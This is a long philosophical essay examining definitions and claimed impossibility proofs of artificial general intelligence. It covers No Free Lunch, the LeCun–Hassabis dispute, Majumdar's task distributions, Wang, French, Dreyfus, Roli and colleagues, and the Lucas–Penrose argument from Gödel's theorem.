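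| 1, 1 | 111, 110 | 1/3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 010, 011 | 1/6 | Guess | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 100, 101 | 1/6 | Guess | 1/2 |

Overall it is right 2/3 of the time. A learner that predicts the value it has seen less often would be right only 1/3 of the time. If the constant functions never occurred and the other six were equally likely, these results would be reversed. A learner's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some patterns over others, therefore helps only if the world has patterns of that kind.

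The theorem rules out above-average success when we count all problems equally. It doesn't rule out success at a great many different tasks in a world with structure. Counting all problems equally is also a strange way to represent our world, because almost all functions on a large number of points are patternless, like the randomly filled table for forty switches, and people rarely need to learn such functions.

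Bruce Edmonds used the theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply, correctly, that it doesn't apply to their measure because they don't weight environments equally, but this reply depends on their assumption that simple environments matter more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their use of a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that justifies the weights. The worked example shows why someone might hesitate to accept that appeal. A preference for constant functions helps when constant functions are common, but logic doesn't guarantee that they are. The preference for simplicity has served science well, but that success depends on what our world happens to be like.

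In a related result that needs no averaging, Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is "Pareto optimal" over all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Even an agent that only turns left can't be beaten everywhere, since some environments reward exactly that. A more intelligent agent is one that does better in the environments we care about, or in more environments by some way of counting.

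### The dilemma about generality

Goldfeder and colleagues turn these limits into an argument against the idea of AGI. They say that a useful definition must be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess. Their main case against existing definitions concerns the requirements of feasibility and consistency, and goes roughly like this:

- A definition of AGI covers either every task or a limited set, such as the tasks humans can do.
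- No system with finite resources can do well at every task.
- A system that is good only at a limited set of tasks isn't general.
- So AGI is either infeasible or not general.

They support the premise about finite resources by citing the No Free Lunch theorem and arguing that a system dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. Neither reason is convincing. The theorem is about performance averaged evenly over problems, and a definition can cover every task without weighting them evenly. The energy argument works only if every task needs its own share, but someone who learns long addition has learned to do infinitely many sums.

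The premise is still true if we take "every task" literally. Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors without using randomness. An opponent can run a copy of it, work out its next move and play whatever beats it. The program then loses every round, though another program could easily win by predicting this opponent's moves. Every non-random program has such an opponent, so none can succeed at everything that some other program can do. Playing at random would limit the losses, but would never exploit the opponent's predictability. Goldfeder and colleagues also mention that standard planning problems become intractable in the worst case, which is a better reason than the argument about energy to doubt that any machine could plan well in all environments.

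The premise that a limited range isn't general depends largely on their view of humans. They discuss two reasons people give for calling humans general, which are that an educated adult can do many different things and that humanity as a whole can specialise in anything from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They think both reasons are circular, because we judge the breadth of our abilities by the tasks we are good at. Evolution fitted us for survival in the physical world, so walking feels easy and chess feels hard, although chess has turned out to be much easier than walking for computers.

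Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human chess player in history. Ordinary computers now play far better than he does, and writing a program that can beat him isn't particularly difficult. They conclude that Carlsen isn't objectively good at chess, only good for a human, because humans are bad at it.

The example is about how well humans play, so it doesn't show that their range of abilities is narrow. Legg and Hutter used another champion to make the opposite point. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Goldfeder and colleagues give better evidence when they point out that some animals can do things humans can't do at a high level, such as navigating by echolocation, which does show that the human range has limits.

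But a range can have limits and still be general. A general hospital, for example, doesn't treat every disease. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they are arguing about a word. They answer that the word matters when it names the goal of a whole field, since researchers who think humans are fully general may aim only to copy them. This is a sensible reason to choose a different goal, but it doesn't show that definitions such as OpenAI's contradict themselves.

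The dilemma is also unfair to the most ambitious definition, universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter define it as a scale with no threshold, on which every agent has a score, even one that acts at random. Goldfeder and colleagues list it as infeasible because no finite system could be strong in all computable environments, but that puts only the top of the scale out of reach. The scale can still measure agents below the top, just as we can measure speeds below the speed of light. Goldfeder and colleagues are also wrong to say that the measure favours ability over adaptability, since an agent starts without knowing which environment it is in and loses reward while it learns.

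### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which they think avoids the feasibility problem. The concept covers human tasks and useful tasks beyond them, but a system only has to be able to adapt to each task, not to have mastered them all already.

The shift from doing to learning doesn't by itself solve the problem, because the learning version of the No Free Lunch theorem is about learners. No system can adapt quickly to every possible task, for the same reason that no learner beats chance over all eight functions. If the proposal is feasible, it is because it leaves out useless tasks. Human tasks and useful tasks share a great deal of structure, which a learner with suitable assumptions can exploit. But the same defence applies equally to definitions of AGI that are restricted to human work.

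They also argue that specialised systems will usually outperform general ones. Training one system on many tasks can make it worse at each if the tasks compete for the same capacity, which is called negative transfer. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded by concentrating on one scientific problem, and they argue that the AI used for that work should not also be the one that folds laundry.

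This may be good engineering advice, but it conflicts with the ideal they propose. A system that can learn to exceed humans at any human task must be able to learn to do laundry, and if it can also learn to work on proteins, it is the kind of machine they advise against building. They accept that one system might match the specialists by sending each task to a specialised part of itself. Specialisation would then be a way to build a general system rather than an alternative to one. Whether shared training helps or harms depends on how much the tasks have in common, which researchers can only find out by experiment.

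### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors, had already publicly debated this with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In December 2025, Hassabis posted on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He wrote that brains are "in fact extremely general". Elon Musk replied that Hassabis was right. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis and Musk argue that the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

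LeCun and his co-authors reply that they think neither idea applies to humans, so they are not confusing the two. They doubt that the brain is even approximately Turing-complete, meaning able to run any program given enough time and memory. Even if it is, they say, this doesn't matter much, because people have finite memory, time and attention. They say we can represent only an "infinitesimal fraction" of all possible functions.

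That claim about fractions is true. A grid of ten squares by ten can hold 2¹⁰⁰ different black-and-white pictures, or about 10³⁰. There are about 2 to the power of 10³⁰ functions that answer yes or no for each picture, so a system able to hold any one of them would need about 10³⁰ bits of memory. A brain has at most about 10¹⁵ connections between its neurons, so even at a hundred bits per connection it could hold only 10¹⁷ bits, too few by a factor of 10¹³. But every computer on Earth would fall short too, and nearly all of these functions are patternless lists of answers. Our inability to learn them doesn't make us more specialised than any other finite system, and we are unlikely to miss being able to.

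The argument from Turing machines has the opposite fault of proving too much. A home computer from the 1980s is also Turing-complete in this approximate sense, and nobody thinks it was generally intelligent. It could run any program that someone gave it, within the limits of its memory, but it couldn't find the program for itself. If Hassabis means that brains can also find the programs they need, the claim is more interesting, but it has exceptions. For any program that predicts sequences of zeros and ones, there is a computable sequence that always does the opposite of what the program predicts, as in the rock-paper-scissors example. If the brain is a kind of computer, such a sequence exists for brains too, unless someone explains the rule.

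Part of this dispute is about what the word "general" means. Hassabis distinguishes general from universal intelligence, which implies that a general intelligence need not succeed in every computable environment. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that humans have an "incredible ability to adapt and specialize" within the range that evolution prepared them for. No experiment could decide whether that ability should be called "general". In 2007 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind with Hassabis, called the human brain "quite specialised" but did not conclude that the search for general machines was a mistake.

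The substantive question is how far human learning extends beyond the tasks our brains evolved for. Reading is some five thousand years old, too recent for our brains to have evolved for it, yet almost any child can learn it with teaching, which suggests a wide ability to learn. But no amount of practice lets a person multiply thousand-digit numbers in their head or picture a four-dimensional object as clearly as a chair. Psychologists can study these limits whatever they call the abilities within them.

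LeCun and Hassabis also disagree about machines. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that in May 2026 Hassabis thought AGI possible within five years. LeCun, who denied that current language models are intelligent, quoted a saying adapted from the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know". Their views of intelligence are closer than they sound, since both now explain it by what a system can learn or work out. They disagree about which machines have that ability, and arguments about Carlsen can't settle that.

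### AGI relative to a distribution of tasks

Majumdar argues that "this system is AGI" is neither true nor false until the speaker names a distribution, the probabilities with which different tasks occur. He treats AGI as a relation, written

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

where A is the system, T is the family of tasks, μ is their distribution (not a single environment, as it was in the formula for universal intelligence), Π is the method of scoring and B is the budget of time, memory and other resources. To count as AGI, a system must meet nine requirements under these conditions. They include competence on a large enough share of tasks, fast adaptation, better performance on new tasks after practice on others, and resistance to small changes in a task.

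The basic idea is sound. A system that answers 95 per cent of a set of questions correctly may score far lower if the hard ones become more common. The No Free Lunch theorem is a similar result about learning, and the problem of choosing a reference machine shows that even universal intelligence depends on a choice of weights. But several of Majumdar's theorems prove less than he claims.

He proves that a system can be AGI under one distribution and not another by using distributions with only one task each. A program that can add but can't translate passes if every task is addition and fails if every task is translation. This is true, but few people would call either distribution a test of generality.

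He also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can stop a system from being AGI, but his proof requires a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. Suppose the definition allows failure on 5 per cent of tasks and a system fails on 1 per cent. If less than 4 per cent of the total probability moves between tasks, the failure rate can't rise above 5 per cent, so the system still meets this requirement. Only a system already at the limit is vulnerable to arbitrarily small changes. The theorem on robustness has the same flaw, because it counts harm to any task as a violation, even when the definition explicitly allows harm to a few.

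Another theorem shows that a system's expected score under the least favourable distribution equals its score on its worst task, since the distribution could consist of that task alone. Majumdar concludes that there is no concept of AGI independent of the distribution. But "scores at least 80 per cent on every task in the family" is such a concept. It is very demanding, and adding one impossible task to the family would make it unattainable, but it is well defined, as he admits earlier in the paper when he discusses worst-case guarantees.

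One of the nine requirements is that access to external tools must raise a system's average score by a fixed amount. A system that already had a perfect score on every task couldn't meet this requirement, so, oddly, it wouldn't count as AGI.

Majumdar also argues that no program can examine the description of any system and always decide correctly whether it is AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. This wouldn't prevent engineers from establishing that one particular system is AGI. It also isn't clear that the theorem applies if the tasks used to test for AGI are finite in number and each has a time limit, since an examiner could in principle run the system on all of them and add up the results.

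Most claims about AGI are better described as incomplete than as undefined, and many definitions already supply some of what is missing. OpenAI's charter selects tasks by their economic value, and Hendrycks and colleagues give equal weight to ten abilities. A forecast that machines will outperform people at most paid work by 2035 is definite enough to turn out wrong, although Majumdar calls forecasts of AGI category errors if they don't specify the tasks. His demand for specified tasks has more force against people who change the distribution of tasks mid-argument, for instance by measuring a system on examination questions and then calling it general on the assumption that it will do as well at the work the examinations were meant to prepare people for.

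## Whether a general machine must resemble a human

A definition of AGI can list tasks that humans do without requiring a machine to do them the way humans do. A bookkeeping program might produce accounts as accurate as a professional's in under a second, without any of the mental steps an accountant goes through. It would be human-level at bookkeeping because its results match a professional's, but it would not be human-like, because neither its behaviour nor the process behind it resembles a person's.

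Some arguments that AGI is impossible show at most that no machine will be human-like. They count against a human-level machine only if a general machine must resemble humans in some way, and the required resemblance differs from one argument to another.

### Ways of resembling a mind

The program and the accountant are alike in results if both produce correct accounts. They would be alike in outward behaviour only if the program also worked as slowly as the accountant and made the same kinds of mistakes, such as occasionally swapping two digits. They would be alike in inner process only if the program reached its totals by the same mental steps, or even by the same pattern of nerve activity.

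In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, describes a person and a computer each as three sequences: perceptions, internal states and actions. In this framework, definitions of AI differ in which parts of the computer's description must match the person's.

| Wang's type | What must match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Structure** | Perceptions, internal states and actions | A faithful simulation of the brain |
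| **Behaviour** | Perceptions and actions | The Turing test |
| **Capability** | Solutions to particular problems | Doing the jobs people do |
| **Function** | The way one ability, such as planning, turns problems into solutions | Most textbook AI |
| **Principle** | The way a whole history of experience leads to a whole course of action | Theories of rational decision |

A machine can resemble a human in the results it achieves, which is a likeness in capability, or in its inner process, where the strictest likeness is having the same structure. A machine can work on the same principle as a human and still behave very differently, because two systems that learn in the same way will act differently if they have had different experiences.

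Wang denies that these five approaches lead to the same result. For instance, a perfect model of a brain need not behave like a person, because human behaviour also depends on a human body and past. He also rejects defining intelligence by capability, because people tend to stop thinking that a problem requires intelligence once a computer has solved it, and they don't consider a program intelligent if it solves a problem by trying every possibility.

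His own definition is of the principle type. He proposes that intelligence is "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". An intelligent system has limited memory and speed, works under time pressure, and must accept tasks its makers never planned for. Humans fit this description, but many other things might too. By this definition, a conventional program that follows a fixed procedure has no intelligence, however useful it is.

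Wang defines intelligence by the attempt to adapt, whether or not it succeeds, so a system could adapt constantly, achieve very little and still be intelligent. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving slightly more weight to success at tasks, as we do when we call an animal or a human expert intelligent. Success would have to count for much more in a definition of AGI, since few people would apply the term to a machine that failed at every task it tried.

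### The Turing test measures likeness as well as ability

The interrogator in a Turing test has to tell a machine from a person by their typed replies, so a machine that is better than people at something must hide it to pass. A machine that instantly multiplied two ten-digit numbers would give itself away. In the specimen conversation Alan Turing published in 1950, the answer to 34,957 plus 70,764 comes after about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred.

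Turing knew that a machine might think very differently from a human and so fail his test. As Wang points out, he called this objection "a very strong one" and offered the test only as a sufficient condition for thinking, so a machine that fails it may still think.

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French accepts that anything that passed the Turing test would be intelligent, but argues that the test is useless in practice because it is so hard for anything that isn't human. He imagines a northern island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't agree on what flying is, so they certify a machine as able to fly only if they can't distinguish it from a seagull on a radar screen. Bullets and soap bubbles rightly fail, but so do helicopters, jet aircraft, bats and albatrosses, because the test requires flying like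 one of the island's seagulls.

### Questions that depend on a human life

French calls his questions for exposing a machine "subcognitive" because the answers reveal unconscious associations between ideas. People recognise "butter" as a word more quickly just after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog". An interrogator could measure such differences in a group of volunteers the day before the test, then see which candidate's timings are closer to the volunteers'.

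Other questions that French proposes look like ordinary requests for an opinion. He would have people rate, from 0 to 10, how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, and "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear or the surname of a glamorous film star. Most English speakers would think "Flugblogs" an awful name for a cereal but "Flugly" a rather sweet one for a bear, because "Flugly" suggests "snugly" and "cuddly" as well as "ugly". He also proposes asking people to rate dry leaves as hiding places and grand pianos as wheelbarrows. He argues that nobody could ban such questions fairly, because any broad set of questions about analogies and categories relies on the same associations.

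Those associations come partly from having a human body. French describes a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. Bicycles, long trousers and crowded corridors would mean something different to it. Enough questions would reveal this, although nobody thinks intelligence depends on where the eyes are. A later paper, *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), concludes that only a physical, social and behavioural "carbon copy of ourselves" could pass.

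That conclusion now looks too strong. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a computer without a body could find suitable answers in the statistics of a large body of text. His program searched 350 million web pages for words that occur together. *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* reports that it failed on even simple examples, because it ignored context and how the words were related. This could happen with "purse" and "weapon", which may often appear together because people carry weapons in purses. Their co-occurrence would then be poor evidence of whether a purse could be used to hit someone.

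Today's language models use far more context than a count of neighbouring words does. People write about teddy bears and piles of leaves, so text preserves at least some of the associations that French thought a machine could get only by living as we do. It may not preserve enough of them for a model to withstand a hundred well-chosen questions. But the more successful such models are, the weaker the claim that a machine needs a human-like life to give human-like answers.

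### An alien that fails

Suppose an engineer from another planet learns English in a week, repairs a power station and drafts a workable trade agreement. Asked to rate "Flugly" as a name for a teddy bear, it gives a zero, because nothing on its planet is cuddly. It fails the Turing test, but it could meet Morris and colleagues' standard for Competent AGI, apart from not being artificial, and it does very well by Chollet's measure of learning efficiency.

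The alien would have more trouble meeting Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which tests ten human abilities. If it had no eyes and used echolocation, it would lose the tenth of the score that goes to visual processing, however well it navigated. A definition can therefore require likeness to humans through its choice of tests, without stating that requirement.

French doesn't rule out intelligent machines. He thinks someone could in theory build a machine that falls off bicycles and smells sewage as we do, and he says that intelligence in general doesn't need human associations. He thinks it does need some network of overlapping associations, because categories have no sharp edges. Shoes aren't normally food, for example, but they can be to someone who hasn't eaten for ten days. The alien presumably has such a network, and nothing in French's argument rules out a computer having one.

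### Dreyfus on relevance

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began criticising AI research in the 1960s, argued that intelligence depends on sensing what matters in a situation. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007), he recalls that Marvin Minsky, who led MIT's AI laboratory, expected a few million facts to give a computer common sense. Dreyfus thought that storing the facts would be easier than getting the program to find the few that mattered at a given moment.

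Minsky suggested giving the program a "frame" for each typical situation, such as a birthday party, that lists the facts normally relevant to it. But the program must first recognise that it is at a birthday party. To do that, it needs to know which features of the room are relevant, which requires another frame, and so on without end. Even a good frame leaves out facts that could matter. Someone betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age, record and jockey, but one day the decisive fact may be that the horse is allergic to goldenrod.

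Dreyfus drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty to explain how people avoid this problem. In his account, practice changes how a situation looks to us, so we don't have to search a store of facts. For example, a teacher in a warm classroom feels drawn to open a window and pays no attention to the chalk dust in the corners. He thought this bodily know-how was the basis of more abstract thinking.

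The argument from the regress of frames is a good objection to programs that look up explicit descriptions by rule. But a network that learns from examples doesn't choose among frames that a programmer has written. A language model can connect an allergic horse with a track lined with goldenrod even though nobody gave it a rule about horses and flowers. It is less clear how reliably such models take relevant facts into account over weeks of work when nobody has mentioned them, and experiments are needed to find out.

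Dreyfus admired a computer model of a rabbit's sense of smell by the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, in which each newly significant smell reorganises the animal's whole perceptual world. He proposed adding reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, to explain how the rabbit approaches and eats a carrot. But he argued that things are significant to us because of our needs, our size and our ways of moving, so a program able to act intelligently in our world would need "a model of a body very much like ours", along with our desires, pains and culture. He thought there was no chance of anyone building that.

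The rabbit is a problem for this last step, because it has neither a human body nor a human culture and still senses what is relevant to it. So on Dreyfus's own account, sensing relevance requires needs or goals, but they don't have to be human ones. He brings in the human body because he wants the machine to deal with what matters to humans.

A machine that did human work would have to know what matters to people. If it wrote a school timetable, for example, it should know that nobody wants a lesson at six in the morning. But knowing this is different from feeling it. A vet can learn what frightens dogs without being frightened by the same things, and a machine might learn our preferences from what we write and choose. A defender of Dreyfus could reply that such second-hand knowledge will always have gaps. That may be true, but the gaps would rule out AGI as OpenAI defines it only if they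 were frequent enough to spoil most kinds of work.

The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland similarly argued in 2020 that machines are not "in the world". If being in the world means having a body that acts on things, the objection applies to a program on a server but not to a robot working in a kitchen. If it means growing up among people and having something at stake, the objection applies to the robot too. But then it shows only that the robot lacks a human kind of life, and a further argument is needed to show that the robot cannot do a wide range of work.

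### Uses that nobody can list in advance

Descartes called reason a "universal instrument" but thought that a machine would need a separate arrangement of parts for each kind of action, so no machine could have enough parts to act as we do in "all the contingencies of life" (both quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*). Universal Turing machines remove this difficulty, because a single mechanism can run any program. It is harder to say whether any program could cope with contingencies that its makers did not foresee.

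Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that none could. Their argument concerns affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an agent's surroundings offer it, and goes roughly like this:

- General intelligence requires finding new uses for things.
- Nobody can list all the uses of a thing in advance, or deduce one use from another.
- An algorithm can find only what follows from the categories its makers gave it.
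- So no algorithm can have general intelligence.

An engine block is normally part of a car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis or a paperweight, its cylinders can hold wine bottles, and its corners can crack coconuts. A planning program could deduce the last use if it were given the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. Without those facts, Roli and colleagues say, it could not deduce that use from any amount of reasoning about paperweights. They compare a program's possibilities to Lego bricks, which fit together in an enormous number of ways but only as their shapes allow, whereas a child with sticky tape and a knife can ignore those shapes.

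They apply the argument to every process that a Turing machine can run, including programs that learn from probabilities and programs that control robots. What they require of a general machine is closer to being alive than to resembling a human. They credit crows and chimpanzees with the same ability to improvise, and even bacteria with a limited form of it.

Even if nobody can list all the possibilities, an algorithm may still be able to find them. Nobody can list every English sentence, yet a short program can keep producing new ones. The categories a program starts with can also be very basic. If a robot receives only points of light and the pressure on its grippers, and can only move its motors, "good for cracking coconuts" doesn't have to be one of its original categories, because the robot could learn that pattern by dropping coconuts on things. Roli and colleagues would call this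 a new combination of old elements. But a brain also combines the activity of cells, and they don't explain why those combinations can produce real novelty when combinations of sensor readings can't.

Their view may also be one that no discovery could count against. They say that an algorithm can't find properties that were not "at least implicitly" present in its original categories. If a robot discovered an unexpected use for an engine block, a defender could say that the use had been implicit from the start. The premise would then no longer predict any limit on what a robot can do.

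Roli and colleagues attribute the limitation to algorithms having no goals of their own. They argue that organisms have such goals because they build and repair themselves, which makes some things good or bad for them. In AI "agents", inputs entirely determine outputs, and no actions come from the "historicity" of the agents' internal organisation.

The claim about inputs is wrong for any program that has a memory, because its behaviour also depends on what it has stored. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, makes this point about language models, which have gigabytes of learned parameters and a long record of the current conversation. The commenter treats "historicity" as an obscure word for memory, which is not quite fair, because Roli and colleagues use it to mean an organisation that continually rebuilds itself, and a model's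 stored parameters don't rebuild themselves.

The important question is whether a machine must build itself to be general. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that living things can set their own goals, and algorithms can't, because living things build themselves. In *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, he discussed the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI. If he is right, machines will depend on us for their ultimate aims. But employees spend much of their time on problems that someone else has chosen, and a person told to open a coconut must still notice that an engine block could crack it. A machine whose goals come from people could therefore fail Jaeger's standard for agency and still find new uses for things. To rule that out, he would need to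 show that a machine can't improvise unless it sets its own goals.

### Learning from little data

Some researchers ask for a different human feature, the ability to learn a great deal from little experience. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn more from less reading, by which he meant far less than a person has read. It would also be more compact than we are and reason better. No person meets this standard, so it is reasonable as a description of what better designs might achieve but not as a minimum for general intelligence.

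Yann LeCun often compares machines with a teenager, who can learn to drive in a few dozen hours of practice, far fewer than machines have needed. The comparison leaves out most of what the teenager brings to the first lesson. A seventeen-year-old has been awake for about 100,000 hours, and has spent many of them watching things move and avoiding collisions. The teenager also has a brain that evolved to learn from such experience. Chollet's measure would count both the prior knowledge and the experience. The teenager might still score higher on it, since so little of that experience was driving, but not by as much as the hours of practice suggest.

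Machines can make up for learning slowly because engineers can copy what one machine has learned to others. A million teenagers who each need 40 hours of driving lessons need 40 million hours in total. A driving program that needed 10 million hours of practice would learn far more slowly than any one teenager, but a million cars could then use it without further practice. This would count as success under a definition based only on results.

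Copying doesn't help when there are few examples to learn from, as with a new disease or a client who keeps her records in her own system. Such cases are common at work, so a machine that always needed a million examples couldn't do most human jobs. A definition that covers a wide enough range of tasks therefore already requires a fair amount of learning efficiency. It could also make learning efficiency a separate requirement, set at the human level, but the range of tasks doesn't imply this.

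Neither Bach nor LeCun argues that machines can't learn efficiently. According to The Decoder, LeCun is working on designs that go beyond present language models. The same article reports that Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's work on Gemini, thinks current systems still can't learn from experience. He said he would probably have called them AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier.

### Aeroplanes and birds

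Wang uses the usual analogy to distinguish ability from resemblance. "To fly" and "to fly as a bird" are both sensible aims for an engineer, but someone who confuses them will reject good designs because they don't resemble a bird. Machines have already achieved several human skills by other methods. A calculator doesn't do arithmetic the way a person does, and AlphaZero learned chess without studying human games.

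The analogy with flight shows that a skill can have more than one mechanism, but not that every human skill does. Flight is also much easier to recognise than intelligence, because people disagree about whether a correct answer is intelligent if the machine reached it in the wrong way. This disagreement matters less for definitions based on performance, because people can check whether a bridge stands or a translation is accurate without settling what intelligence is.

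Some work depends directly on human reactions. A comedian has to know what an audience will find funny, and usually judges this partly by finding it funny too. A machine might instead predict laughter from other people's responses. If such predictions worked only for familiar jokes, a machine would need to find things funny itself to do comedy well. Being unable to do comedy would matter a great deal under a definition of AGI that requires all human tasks, but very little under one that requires most paid work.

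Goldfeder and colleagues go further and object to human-centred definitions in general. They call imitating humans "far too limited a goal" for AI, and suspect that people equate human intelligence with generality out of an "urge for self-flattery". In Musser's article, Ben Goertzel more mildly calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

The charge is fair against definitions that require a machine to think or behave like us, but weaker against those that use human results as a standard. Someone who wants to know when machines could take over a job needs to compare their work with that of the people who do it now, and the comparison doesn't stop a machine from doing better. People may also find it easier to supervise a machine whose mistakes resemble their own, because they know where to look for them. That is a reason to prefer a human-like machine for some work, but it doesn't show that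 only such a machine could be general.

### What the arguments lose without likeness

French's questions are no argument against AGI if a general machine need not pass for human, as he would have agreed. The argument in Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* is also highly vulnerable if the machine need not resemble a human. According to Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, it relies on the claim that nobody can perfectly model or emulate the human neurocognitive system. This assumes that AGI requires likeness of structure, the strictest kind in Wang's table. Without that assumption, Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that only a perfect copy could do what the human system does.

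The final step of Dreyfus's argument, the need for a body like ours, fails, but the problem of relevance remains because an alien or a machine must also pick out what matters from everything it knows. Fjelland's objection holds only if competence requires a stake in the world or a place in it.

The argument by Roli and colleagues depends on a machine's likeness to living things, not to humans, so it isn't weakened if a general machine need not resemble a human. It relies in particular on the claim that a system without goals of its own can't improvise. If the definition of AGI lets people set the goals, that claim has to be judged as a prediction about what machines will fail to do.

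## The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose tried to prove that no computer can match the human mind, using a theorem about arithmetic that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

### The theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and exact rules for deriving further statements from them. Because the rules are exact, a computer can list everything the system proves. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel proved in his first incompleteness theorem that every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statement about whole numbers unproved.

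Gödel gave each formula and each proof a code number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. For any such system F, he could then construct a sentence, G(F), that is true exactly when F has no proof of it. If F proved G(F), some number would code that proof. F has enough arithmetic to check that number, so it would also prove the denial of G(F) and would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G(F), so G(F) is true.

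Penrose prefers a version about computer programs. Suppose a program called Checker analyses other programs and reports that some of them run forever, and its reports are never wrong. A second program, Loop, runs Checker on Loop's own code, stops if Checker reports that Loop runs forever, and otherwise keeps running. If Checker made that report, Loop would stop and the report would be wrong. Checker therefore never makes it, and Loop runs forever. Anyone who knows that Checker is never wrong can work this out, but Checker can never report it.

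Some famous conjectures are equivalent to the statement that a certain program runs forever. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It is true exactly when a program that searches for an exception never stops.

### The argument against mechanism

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, applied the theorem to minds. A computer has a finite number of kinds of operation and of starting assumptions, so someone with enough paper could write them down as the rules and axioms of a formal system. The statements that the computer can produce as true would be the theorems of that system. Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline, it runs:

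1. Suppose a formal system F captures everything a certain mathematician can establish.
2. She can see that G(F) is true.
3. F cannot prove G(F).
4. So she can establish something that F can't, and F doesn't capture her abilities after all.
5. The same reasoning applies to any formal system, so she is not a computer.

An engineer could add G(F) to the system as a new axiom, but the enlarged system would have a Gödel sentence of its own. Even a program that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever follows a finite rule, so the system it produces has a Gödel sentence too. Lucas therefore accepts that a machine could imitate any particular piece of mental behaviour, but denies that one machine could imitate all of it. He compares this with the fact that every number has a greater one, although no number is greater than all the others.

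### Knowing that the system is consistent

The proof that G(F) is true depends on F being consistent. The mathematician can prove that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, but F can prove this too. *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman, 1995) explains that a standard system of basic arithmetic, which F contains, already proves this conditional. To establish more than F can, the mathematician must know that F is consistent, which F cannot prove if it is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and Paul Benacerraf raised this objection in the 1960s.

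A mathematician may well know that a familiar system such as basic arithmetic is consistent, since hardly anyone doubts it. But a computer can prove the Gödel sentence of basic arithmetic too, if it starts from the stronger axioms of set theory. The argument works only if she can recognise the consistency of a system that captures her whole mathematical ability, which could be far too complicated for her to survey. Logicians have also been wrong about much simpler systems, such as the one Gottlob Frege built as a foundation for mathematics, which turned out to be inconsistent.

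Lucas replies that a mind can reasonably assert its own consistency on informal grounds. An inconsistent system proves every statement, but people don't accept every statement, and they give up one of two beliefs when they notice that the two conflict. He concludes that people are fallible rather than inconsistent.

That is a sensible description of people, but it doesn't give them an advantage over computers. A program could also treat its own consistency as a well-supported guess, as long as it kept its guesses separate from its proofs. If the mathematician's guesses count as things she has established, F has to include them, and some may be false. If they don't count, she hasn't established that G(F) is true.

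Feferman himself thought a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he found that Penrose's argument did nothing to support his view.

### An algorithm that nobody could know to be sound

Penrose's official conclusion is more careful than the outline above. He concludes that mathematicians don't discover mathematical truths by using "a knowably sound algorithm", where a sound algorithm is one that never produces a falsehood. They could still be using an unsound algorithm, or a sound one that they could never know to be sound. Gödel himself concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole numbers are absolutely unsolvable.

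Penrose (1996), replying to nine critics, accepts that an unknowable algorithm is logically possible but finds it far-fetched. Our remote ancestors had no use for advanced set theory, so he doubts that natural selection could have given them an algorithm that handles it correctly. He thinks selection favoured a general, non-computational capacity for understanding. The evolutionary argument supports the claim that this capacity is general, but not that it is non-computational. A computational ability to learn and reason about many things could also have helped people hunt and build shelters, and later been useful in set theory.

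His separate reply about machines is that even if a mathematical robot's finished program were unimaginably complicated, engineers would know the procedures that produced it and could use them to construct the corresponding formal system. But engineers can know how a system was produced without knowing that it is sound. The developers of a language model have its training program and all its parameters, and they still can't guarantee that everything it asserts will be true.

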